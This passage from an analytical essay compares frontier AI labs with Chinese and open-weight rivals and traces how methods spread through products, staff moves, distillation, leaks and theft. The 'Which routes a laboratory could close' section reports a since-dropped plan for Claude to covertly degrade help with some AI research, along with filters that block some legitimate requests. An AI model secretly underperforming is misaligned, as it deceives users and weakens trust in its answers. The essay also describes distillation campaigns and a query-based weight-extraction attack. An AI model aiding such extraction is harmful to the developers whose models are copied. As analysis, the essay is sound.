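$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j)$$

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. The closed model closest to V4 Pro was GPT-5, then about eight months old.

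This result depends heavily on a few tests. In mathematics, V4 Pro scored between 96% and 97% on three exams, and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. The two models differed much more on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2 (46% against 79%), a private test of rewriting software in another programming language (44% against 78%), and a set of hacking challenges (32% against 71%). CAISI gives each subject equal weight, so the puzzles count for as much as all three mathematics exams. With other weights, the gap could have been shorter.

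CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it didn't select the ones DeepSeek did badly on. The mathematics exams can't show much about a gap when every strong model gets nearly full marks. Eight months is probably a fair estimate of the gap on difficult, unfamiliar work, but a customer with routine tasks might hardly notice it.

### Kimi K3 and the news since July

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model, at designing the visible parts of websites and apps. The ranking came from Arena, a company that evaluates AI models.

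A week later, a joint government evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found a large gap in a different skill. The testers gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The model never took full control of the program, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released models, all closed, had done that before.

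Both findings can be correct, because a model can lead in web design and trail in hacking. Neither supports a claim about AI as a whole. In November 2025, CAISI had similarly described an earlier Kimi model as the best from China but still behind the leading American models.

The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released newer models.

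Reports since then differ on the size of the gap. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found the gap had shrunk to 3% from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the best Chinese model at 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, a difference of 28%.

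Percentage gaps like these are a poor guide to how many months separate two models. The same two models can be 3% apart on one test and 28% apart on another, and the gap shrinks as both approach full marks, even if the trailing model is still as many months behind. Shortly before the November figures, Artificial Analysis changed its method in a way that made Chinese models look slightly worse, so the score of 47 isn't comparable with the 51 that GLM-5.2 scored in June.

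The best recent estimate of the gap in months is for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind. Tom's Hardware presents the hacking result as the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. This appears to be the confusion described above, since Epoch AI measured the gap to an older closed model with a similar score, not the gap to the current leader.

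Tom's Hardware adds that the gap could grow to nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere in Asia and American laboratories have improved their defences against distillation. No test has yet confirmed this forecast.

### Is the gap growing?

yaroslavvb finds that the gap peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since narrowed to between two and three and a half months. The comparison across 17 benchmarks suggests the opposite, a low point in January 2025 and a growing gap ever since. The low point coincides with DeepSeek-R1, which came out less than a month after V3. A trend that starts from one of these models goes down, and a trend that starts from the other goes up. Lambert thought in February 2026 that the gap had held steady at about six months, and expected it to stay between six and nine.

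The gap between open and closed models has narrowed most clearly in hacking skills. UK AISI measured gaps of six to ten months for open models from early and mid-2025, and four to seven months for the two from 2026. But the agency notes that GLM-5.2 had matched closed models only up to February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the agency had seen, and it could not predict when open models would match them. A backward-looking measure can't show those jumps until an open model does. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months in October may be an early sign of them, though it comes from a different set of tests.

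### Turnover among the closed laboratories

Closed laboratories are much closer to each other in capability than to their open rivals. The Decoder reports that the median stay at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was seven weeks, based on models up to June 2026. Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 show how first place changed hands over the preceding months.

| Model in first place | Company | Release | ECI | Weeks in first place |
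|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | at least 5 |

In two of the five changes in the table, one OpenAI model replaced another in first place. The company led for ten weeks from December and for at least twelve from March. Some of the other changes may only reflect measurement error. Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place by less than one point, while the error range on its score is 154.4 to 164.9.

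By the same scores, the lead of one big American laboratory over the next was usually two months or less for models that customers could use in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 in April, a level Google had reached eight weeks earlier. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 that month and was about two months behind.

Staggered release dates can make even these short leads look longer than they are. For example, two laboratories might always be equally good, but one releases a model every January and July and the other every April and October. If each new model beats the last, the public sees a different laboratory take the lead every three months, although neither is ever ahead.

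Unreleased models can have the opposite effect. A company with a far better model in-house might release one just good enough to retake first place, and outsiders would see the same close race. A company's best-known public model is also not always its most capable. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the same month that it released Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview later scored 80% on CAISI's private software test, while Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, scored 61%.

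### Which corrections matter most

On balance, the known errors in the open-weight estimates make the gap look too short. A stricter rule for ties adds two months to Epoch AI's figure, and the gap is about four months longer on private tests than on public ones. These corrections overlap, so adding them together would count some of the error twice. UK AISI may have made the gap look too long by making no special effort to get the best out of the open models, but it expects this to have lowered their results only slightly.

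In mid-2026, the leading laboratories are more likely to be six to eight months ahead in general ability than the three or four months people often quote. Two months is a reasonable estimate for the race between released models, but it could be far off for the closed laboratories themselves. That error is harder to estimate because it depends mostly on what they haven't released.

### Similar scores from different methods

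These short gaps don't show that methods leak quickly, because two laboratories can reach the same score in very different ways. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 and xAI's Grok 4, released half a year earlier, scores 147.4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 86 times as much training compute. Its figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, the two companies could hardly have used the same method. The scores don't show whether Moonshot AI found a more efficient method of its own, built on published work, or learned from the outputs of stronger models.

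Lambert is surprised that the open models have stayed so close when the American companies have far more money, chips and data. He suggests this may be because each further gain in performance requires multiplying the compute. If so, a rival with a tenth of the chips would trail by only a modest number of points, even if it learned nothing from the leader.

A longer gap wouldn't prove that secrecy works, either. If the new limits on renting chips do push Chinese models back to nine months behind, the gap will have grown without any laboratory becoming more secretive. The short gaps of 2026 are good evidence for LeCun's second premise, that rivals catch up fast once they try, but much weaker evidence for his third, that knowledge leaks out whatever a company does to protect it.

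## How does knowledge leave a laboratory that publishes nothing?

LeCun's third premise is that knowledge gets out no matter what a company does to protect it. It can get out through products on sale, staff who change jobs, the text that models generate, other people's publications, the press and theft. Rivals learn from a product what is possible. A departing engineer can take the method and the know-how, but the weights usually get out only through theft.

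### Products on sale

When a company starts selling access to a model, rivals learn of its existence the same day and soon find out what it can do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the encouragement this gives them to the effect of Roger Bannister's four-minute mile. A second runner broke four minutes less than seven weeks after Bannister did.

How long the rest takes depends on what the rival has to build. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of o1. GPT-4 was on sale for a year before a rival matched it. This is probably because a laboratory can try a new kind of post-training on a model it already has, while a much larger model needs more chips and a long training run.

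SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle that has repeated in three periods: early scaling, reasoning, and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). A leader releases an impressive model, others work out the key advances and copy them, and the gap closes until the next jump. The newsletter concludes that "nothing stays secret forever". But each cycle begins with a release, so the pattern is poor evidence about models that a company never releases.

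### Staff who change employers

In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff, including Tom Brown, the GPT-3 paper's first author, left and founded Anthropic. By that December it had described its own 52-billion-weight language model, and in March 2024 it ended GPT-4's lead. The founders already knew how to train large models, so they didn't need stolen files.

California makes such moves easy. The state enforces almost no non-compete agreements, which bar people from working for a rival for some time after they leave a company. Massachusetts did enforce them, and Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that this difference helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology firms around Boston. Californian engineers carried know-how from firm to firm, so each company lost some secrets but gained from those of other companies.

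Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested part of this argument in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006). College-educated men in the valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters in other states. Rates in California's other computer clusters were similar to Silicon Valley's, which suggests that state law mattered and not just local culture. But outside the computer industry, Californians moved no more often than other Americans, so the law can't be the whole explanation. The study also didn't measure what knowledge these men took to their new employers.

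In 2025 the competition for AI researchers became unusually fierce. Meta set up a new laboratory and recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. One recruit, Trapit Bansal, had worked on o1 at OpenAI. Less than a year later Meta released Muse Spark, which was only about two months behind the leaders. The new staff probably helped, but Meta was also spending heavily on chips, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the know-how they brought.

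Some companies have gone to court. In August 2025 xAI accused a former engineer, who had accepted a job at OpenAI, of copying confidential files. The next month it sued OpenAI itself, claiming that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to get its secrets, which OpenAI denied. Such cases are easiest to bring over files, because an engineer who simply remembers which experiments failed leaves no record of taking anything.

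How fast staff carry a secret away depends on how many of them know it. Suppose each has a 1% chance a month of joining a rival. The probability that at least one of *n* people has done so after *t* months is

$$1-0.99^{\,nt}$$

If each person who knows a method independently has a 1% chance of revealing it each month, the chance that it gets out within six months is 45% when ten people know it and over 99% when 100 do. The 1% is invented, but at any similar rate, a company can hardly keep a method secret if its whole training team uses it.

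Researchers also tend to move to jobs that pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves may therefore help explain why the big American laboratories are so close in capability, but they don't explain as well how Chinese developers keep up.

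### What a rival can learn from a model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In the original form of the technique, the student sees the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word, and training reduces

$$L=-\sum_{w}p_T(w\mid x)\,\log p_S(w\mid x)$$

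where *x* is the text so far, *w* runs over the possible next words, and *p<sub>T</sub>* and *p<sub>S</sub>* are the teacher's and student's probabilities. If the teacher gives "river" 60%, "canal" 30% and "road" 10%, the student learns all three figures at once. A customer normally sees only the chosen word, perhaps "river", and would have to repeat the request many times to estimate the rest. Rivals therefore usually train the student to reproduce the teacher's finished text, which teaches it less per word but needs only an ordinary account.

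Rivals can use a model's text in other ways too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a checklist to produce rewards for reinforcement learning. Rivals can also have a model write the thousands of practice tasks that such training needs. The chain of thought is especially valuable because it shows how to reach an answer, not just the answer. Companies often hide it, and Anthropic says that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers.

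*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders could recover a small part of a commercial model's weights by querying it. A model's last step multiplies a list of *h* numbers by a fixed matrix to give a score for every word in its vocabulary. Whatever the prompt, the scores can vary in only *h* independent ways. By collecting enough of them, the team could work out *h*, the model's width, and then the matrix, up to a mathematical ambiguity. This cost less than $20 for each of two small OpenAI models. The attack didn't reveal the other layers, the rest of the architecture, the training data or the failed experiments, and OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to make it harder.

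### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's letter as saying that Chinese firms had moved from collecting chains of thought to combining generated data with large-scale cleaning and further training. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

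Anthropic's later figures were much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that Anthropic, in a letter to the US Senate, attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between April and June. In September Anthropic raised the figure to over 151 million for May to July, either because traffic had surged or because it had found accounts it had missed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists the September figures, which are easier to compare as daily averages because they cover periods of different lengths.

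| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

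Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) adds SenseTime and MiniMax to the list of accused companies. It also reports that Moonshot secretly passed about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. DeepSeek allegedly diverted requests in a similar way. Some of the exchanges in the table may therefore have begun as ordinary customers' questions, and the totals don't show how much text went into training.

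On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations against five companies on Anthropic's list and a sixth, StepFun, that was not on it. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. OpenAI took longer to accuse Moonshot over Kimi K3. In July its president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September OpenAI was alleging large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

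Most of the replies came from the Chinese government. DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's February claims when *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) covered them, and Alibaba did not immediately respond in September (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). After the Kimi K3 launch, China's Ministry of Commerce said the charges "lack any actual evidence". It also argued that many American companies distil Chinese models (CSET translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). In September, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique used by developers worldwide and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

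The ministry is right that distillation is common, but the dispute is about permission. DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows anyone to distil it, while Anthropic forbids rivals to train on Claude's answers and doesn't sell Claude in China. It is awkward for American companies to complain, though, because many people accuse them of training on other people's work without permission, as Computer Weekly points out.

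Outsiders can't properly check the accusations because the companies hold the records. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, payment patterns and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The accusations help its case for controls on chip exports to China, which it has long supported. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and admitting that rivals can copy its product was unlikely to reassure investors. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well such a company can defend its lead.

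Without relying on company records, researchers can look for signs that one model was trained on another's outputs. They count the words and phrases that each model overuses and group models with similar patterns. Epoch AI notes that such comparisons could mean DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but it is unsure how much weight to give them. The web contains a lot of AI-written text, so a model can come to overuse the same phrases as another even if its developer didn't set out to copy anything.

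### How much distillation helps

DeepSeek's experiments show how much a model can learn from another model's outputs. The company trained several smaller models on 800,000 examples (about 4 billion tokens) produced mainly with R1. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition; MATH, an easier set of mathematics problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
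|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student model scores nearly as high as R1 on the easier mathematics test but more than 20 percentage points lower on each of the other tests. The middle column alone would suggest that distillation had copied almost all of R1's ability.

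A large campaign could collect far more text than DeepSeek used. If each of MiniMax's exchanges contained about 10,000 tokens, ten million exchanges would total 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by much more for a narrow one such as school mathematics. It doubts that this would make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. Epoch AI admits that its evidence is thin, and it includes one open model that needed a sixth as much training data but also benefited from other improvements.

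Lambert thinks the benefits of distillation vary by skill. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he explains that a laboratory with no training pipeline for a skill can gain a lot from a little data taken from the best model. He considers most distillation fairly harmless, such as using a model to clean up existing data. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually needs reinforcement learning on its own attempts, and the developer has to provide the chips and practice tasks for that.

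Distillation can start almost as soon as a model is released. Anthropic says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That speed weakens another of the Chinese commerce ministry's defences, that the interval between American and Chinese releases is short. But a rival can only distil a model whose outputs it can obtain. Z.ai reportedly tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up because the defences were too strong, and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

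### Missing pieces that others publish

A closed model can become easier to copy even if nobody learns anything from its developer. Other groups publish software, data and experiments that fill in what the developer withheld, and each publication makes the next attempt cheaper. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade.

His best example is Megatron-LM, a set of programs from the chip company Nvidia. The 175 billion weights of a model like GPT-3 fill 350 gigabytes when stored at two bytes each. Nvidia's largest chips held 80 gigabytes in 2021, so a developer had to split the model across several chips without leaving them idle. OpenAI's paper described GPT-3's architecture but not the software that did this.

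Nvidia had first released Megatron in September 2019 for a model with 8 billion weights, based on OpenAI's earlier GPT-2. Part of each transformer layer multiplies its input *X* by a large matrix *A*, applies a simple function *f* to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix *B*. Megatron cuts *A* into left and right halves and *B* into top and bottom halves, so that

$$f(XA)\,B=f(XA_1)\,B_1+f(XA_2)\,B_2$$

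One chip computes the first term and a second chip computes the other. They exchange numbers only once, to add the two results. If Nvidia had cut *A* into top and bottom halves instead, the chips would also have had to exchange numbers before applying *f*.

In April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper, Nvidia and its partners published an expanded version of Megatron that could train models larger than GPT-3. Meta used Megatron code for OPT-175B. EleutherAI, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and the international research project BigScience also used Megatron code for their models. A student who had replicated GPT-2 said that with this code and enough money, a high-school student could do the same. Sid Black of EleutherAI found Megatron frustrating and slow to adapt, though very fast once it worked.

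Nvidia's Megatron code let anyone download some of the know-how of large-scale training, though users still had to pay for the chips. OpenAI had no control over what Nvidia published, and Nvidia had a commercial reason to share the code, since it sells more chips when more companies train large models.

### Leaks to the press

Journalists mostly reveal that a project exists. In February 2020, Karen Hao reported that OpenAI was secretly working on a system trained on images and text. This was probably DALL-E, which OpenAI announced 11 months later, or early work towards it. Reports about Q* and Strawberry gave similar warning of o1.

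Sometimes a leak includes part of the method, as with the report on recurrent depth in Astra. In July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release, SemiAnalysis published what it said were the model's main specifications, including about 1.8 trillion weights divided among 16 "experts", only two of which work on each word. OpenAI never confirmed the details. Rivals took another eight months to match GPT-4, so even if the leak was accurate, knowing the broad design was not enough to catch up quickly.

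Researchers at different companies also talk to each other. At least two developers at leading laboratories told Cottier that information about secret models sometimes spreads this way. Researchers could share much more useful detail in private than a newspaper article would contain, but nobody can measure how often they do.

### Theft

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved plans for infrastructure. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Prosecutors said the engineer, Linwei Ding, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. Google discovered the uploads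 in December 2023, about a year and a half later. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

Whoever steals a model's weights can run it as soon as they have suitable chips. The closest public example is LLaMA, a language model whose weights Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted them publicly online. For his 2022 study, Cottier asked the security specialist Jeffrey Ladish about stolen models. The only case Ladish knew of was an exercise in which Microsoft's staff attacked the company to test its defences. Since then, no leading laboratory is known to have lost the weights of a frontier model. This is only weak reassurance, because a careful thief could copy the weights without the victim ever noticing.

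*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from RAND, an American policy institute, identified 38 ways attackers could get at a model's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into computers. A thief who got the weights would still not have the team that made them. The report defined five levels of security, each meant to stop more capable attackers. It concluded that a laboratory could not yet reliably protect its weights against the most capable states, and that doing so would take years of work and government help. In the meantime, it recommended keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access.

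### Which routes a laboratory could close

A laboratory can stop knowledge from leaving through its product by keeping the model to itself, but then it gives up sales that help pay for the next one. A less costly option is to sell the model and make distillation harder. EconoTimes reports that, by Anthropic's own early count in October, new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%. Some honest customers had to rewrite their software, and the filters could block legitimate requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Anthropic warns customers that one temporary fix can make the model produce much more text, which they pay for.

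Such measures can also damage goodwill toward a company. In June Anthropic said it would secretly limit Claude's help with certain kinds of AI research, and that it expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) objected to a model that corrupts its answers without telling the user. Anthropic dropped the policy after an outcry from researchers.

Stopping people from leaving is harder. A Californian company can't rely on non-compete agreements, though it can offer shares that staff lose if they leave. It has more power over staff outside California. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some British staff to non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them. When rivals catch up within months, much of what a person knows is out of date after a year. But researchers who want to publish and to choose their next job may prefer another employer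 from the start.

Sharing a method with fewer people protects it against job moves, press leaks and theft, but it slows the laboratory's own research. If only ten people know how a method works, several hundred colleagues can't check it, improve it or notice that it would solve their own problem. Strict limits on access to the weights also slow research, because researchers need them for experiments.

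A laboratory can avoid supplying any of the missing pieces itself, but it cannot close the remaining route alone, because the pieces come from universities, chip makers and competitors.

### What a rival still needs

A rival that knows the method still needs compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Those two companies also used much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that they still had to find out what works, despite the knowledge they had borrowed. A team that lacks know-how needs even more experiments.

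Even a rival that understood everything on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own model, by Epoch AI's rough figure. If the leading laboratories are six to eight months ahead of open-weight developers, not knowing the method can explain at most three to five months of that gap. It probably explains less, since rivals also spend time waiting for chips and testing their models.

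## How much of frontier progress can outsiders still see?

Customers can learn what a released model does, but not how its developer built it or what else the company has kept back. Research papers used to supply much of that information. The leading companies now publish fewer of them, so outsiders rely more on safety documents, a few visiting evaluators, legal disclosures and, in mathematics, proofs that a computer can check.

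### What a paper adds to a product

A detailed paper describes the method, so rivals don't have to guess which of many plausible changes worked. Some papers, such as DeepSeek's paper on R1, also describe what didn't work, which nobody could have learned by querying the finished model.

A paper can also show how performance changes with scale, whereas a customer sees one model at one size. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave away very little of this. Its researchers fitted the equation

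$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c$$

to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Here *C* is compute, *L* is the model's average error in predicting text, and *c* is the error that no amount of compute can remove. The fitted curve predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. But OpenAI didn't print the values of *a*, *b* and *c*, and it gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so a rival could hardly have used the curve to plan its own training run.

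Finally, a claim in a paper can be precise enough for others to test. Without a paper, it may be unclear which system a company tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the finished version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did worse on the ARC-AGI puzzles than the preview version that had set a record. After OpenAI's gold-medal score at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked how the model's architecture differed from earlier ones and what each problem had cost, but OpenAI didn't say.

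### From GPT-2 to six-month delays

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It published the method but held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It then released larger versions in stages, and released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer scientists from Brown University had already published their own copy in August.

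OpenAI and DeepMind delayed their papers on GPT-3 and Gopher by months but still described how they had built the models. OpenAI stopped sharing those details with GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake.

Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer. In April 2025, current and former researchers told the Financial Times that the company had tightened its internal reviews and now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today. Leads between the big American laboratories often last two months or less, so a paper held for six months will often describe something competitors have already matched.

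A group of academics led from Stanford has tried to measure such changes with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. It then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026, *Frontier Lag*). IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The academics had revised their questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't mean that the same companies disclosed a third less.

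Companies have also kept whole models to themselves. In late 2024, Anthropic removed from its website the promise that Claude 3.5 Opus would arrive "later this year". Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* repeats SemiAnalysis's claim that Anthropic had finished the model and was using it to generate training data for the smaller, cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Bloomberg had reported that the project was behind schedule. A missing AI model could just as easily mean a disappointing training run as a secret success, so it is weaker evidence than the missing physics papers from which Georgy Flerov inferred a bomb project.

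### Detailed papers from China

Several Chinese laboratories still publish long technical reports and release their models' weights. In its December 2024 report on V3, DeepSeek disclosed that the model has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are used for each token, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek put the cost of the final run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, which added that the reasoning training had cost $294,000.

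Even these laboratories don't release their training data. They have less to lose from publishing than the leaders do, because a rival that is already ahead gains little from their methods. Openness also helps them attract users and staff. Their papers are probably outsiders' best guide to how today's strongest models work. But Chinese models trail the best American ones by six to eight months, so the papers are at least that far out of date.

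### Reasons to publish and reasons to hold back

LeCun's main argument for publishing is that researchers can fool themselves when nobody outside checks their work. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* gives an example from October 2025. Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. Weil's mistake didn't last long because he made it in public. However, at least one of the OpenAI researchers who repeated the claim knew what GPT-5 had done, so the episode was partly careless publicity.

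The risk of misuse is the strongest reason to withhold results. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports concern that models with growing mathematical and hacking skills could threaten the encryption that protects digital systems. A laboratory whose model found a way to break the RSA cipher would have good reason to warn banks and governments, and to publish only after they had changed their software. This justifies delaying one dangerous result, but not everything the model produces.

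The commercial argument for secrecy covers much more, because almost any detail about a frontier model might help a competitor. Some of these details also matter for safety, so companies can't publish everything relevant to safety and still keep all their trade secrets. For example, OpenAI's use of recurrent depth in Astra was both a trade secret and a concern for safety researchers.

### The mathematics OpenAI held back in 2026

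On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. An unreleased model had produced the proof. Later that month, OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, but the company didn't publish the solutions.

OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but the mathematicians set up an independent, unpaid group instead. Members of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, and more than 600 people answered its request for views. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. If companies do so anyway, the group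 wants them to release significant results as soon as possible, along with the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the cost. It also wants them to report how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts from an unreleased model on 6 October, in 372 groups of related results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI included summaries of the reasoning and said the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each group answers one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of them. But OpenAI didn't release the model's name, the prompts or the computing time for each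 problem.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Outside readers could now find such errors, but many disliked the release. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called it a display of power (The Indian Express, *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*). In September, 25 leading mathematicians had already complained that laboratories often rushed to announce solutions, leaving no time for a proper write-up (Mint, *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*).

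### Eleven weeks for Yang–Mills

The longest documented delay of the autumn was for a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium Prize problem has two parts: showing that the theory has a rigorous mathematical foundation, and showing that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the first part. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post on a physics blog hosted by Columbia University, quotes OpenAI's dates. The model finished the written proof on 9 September, and OpenAI then waited until 16 October for a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

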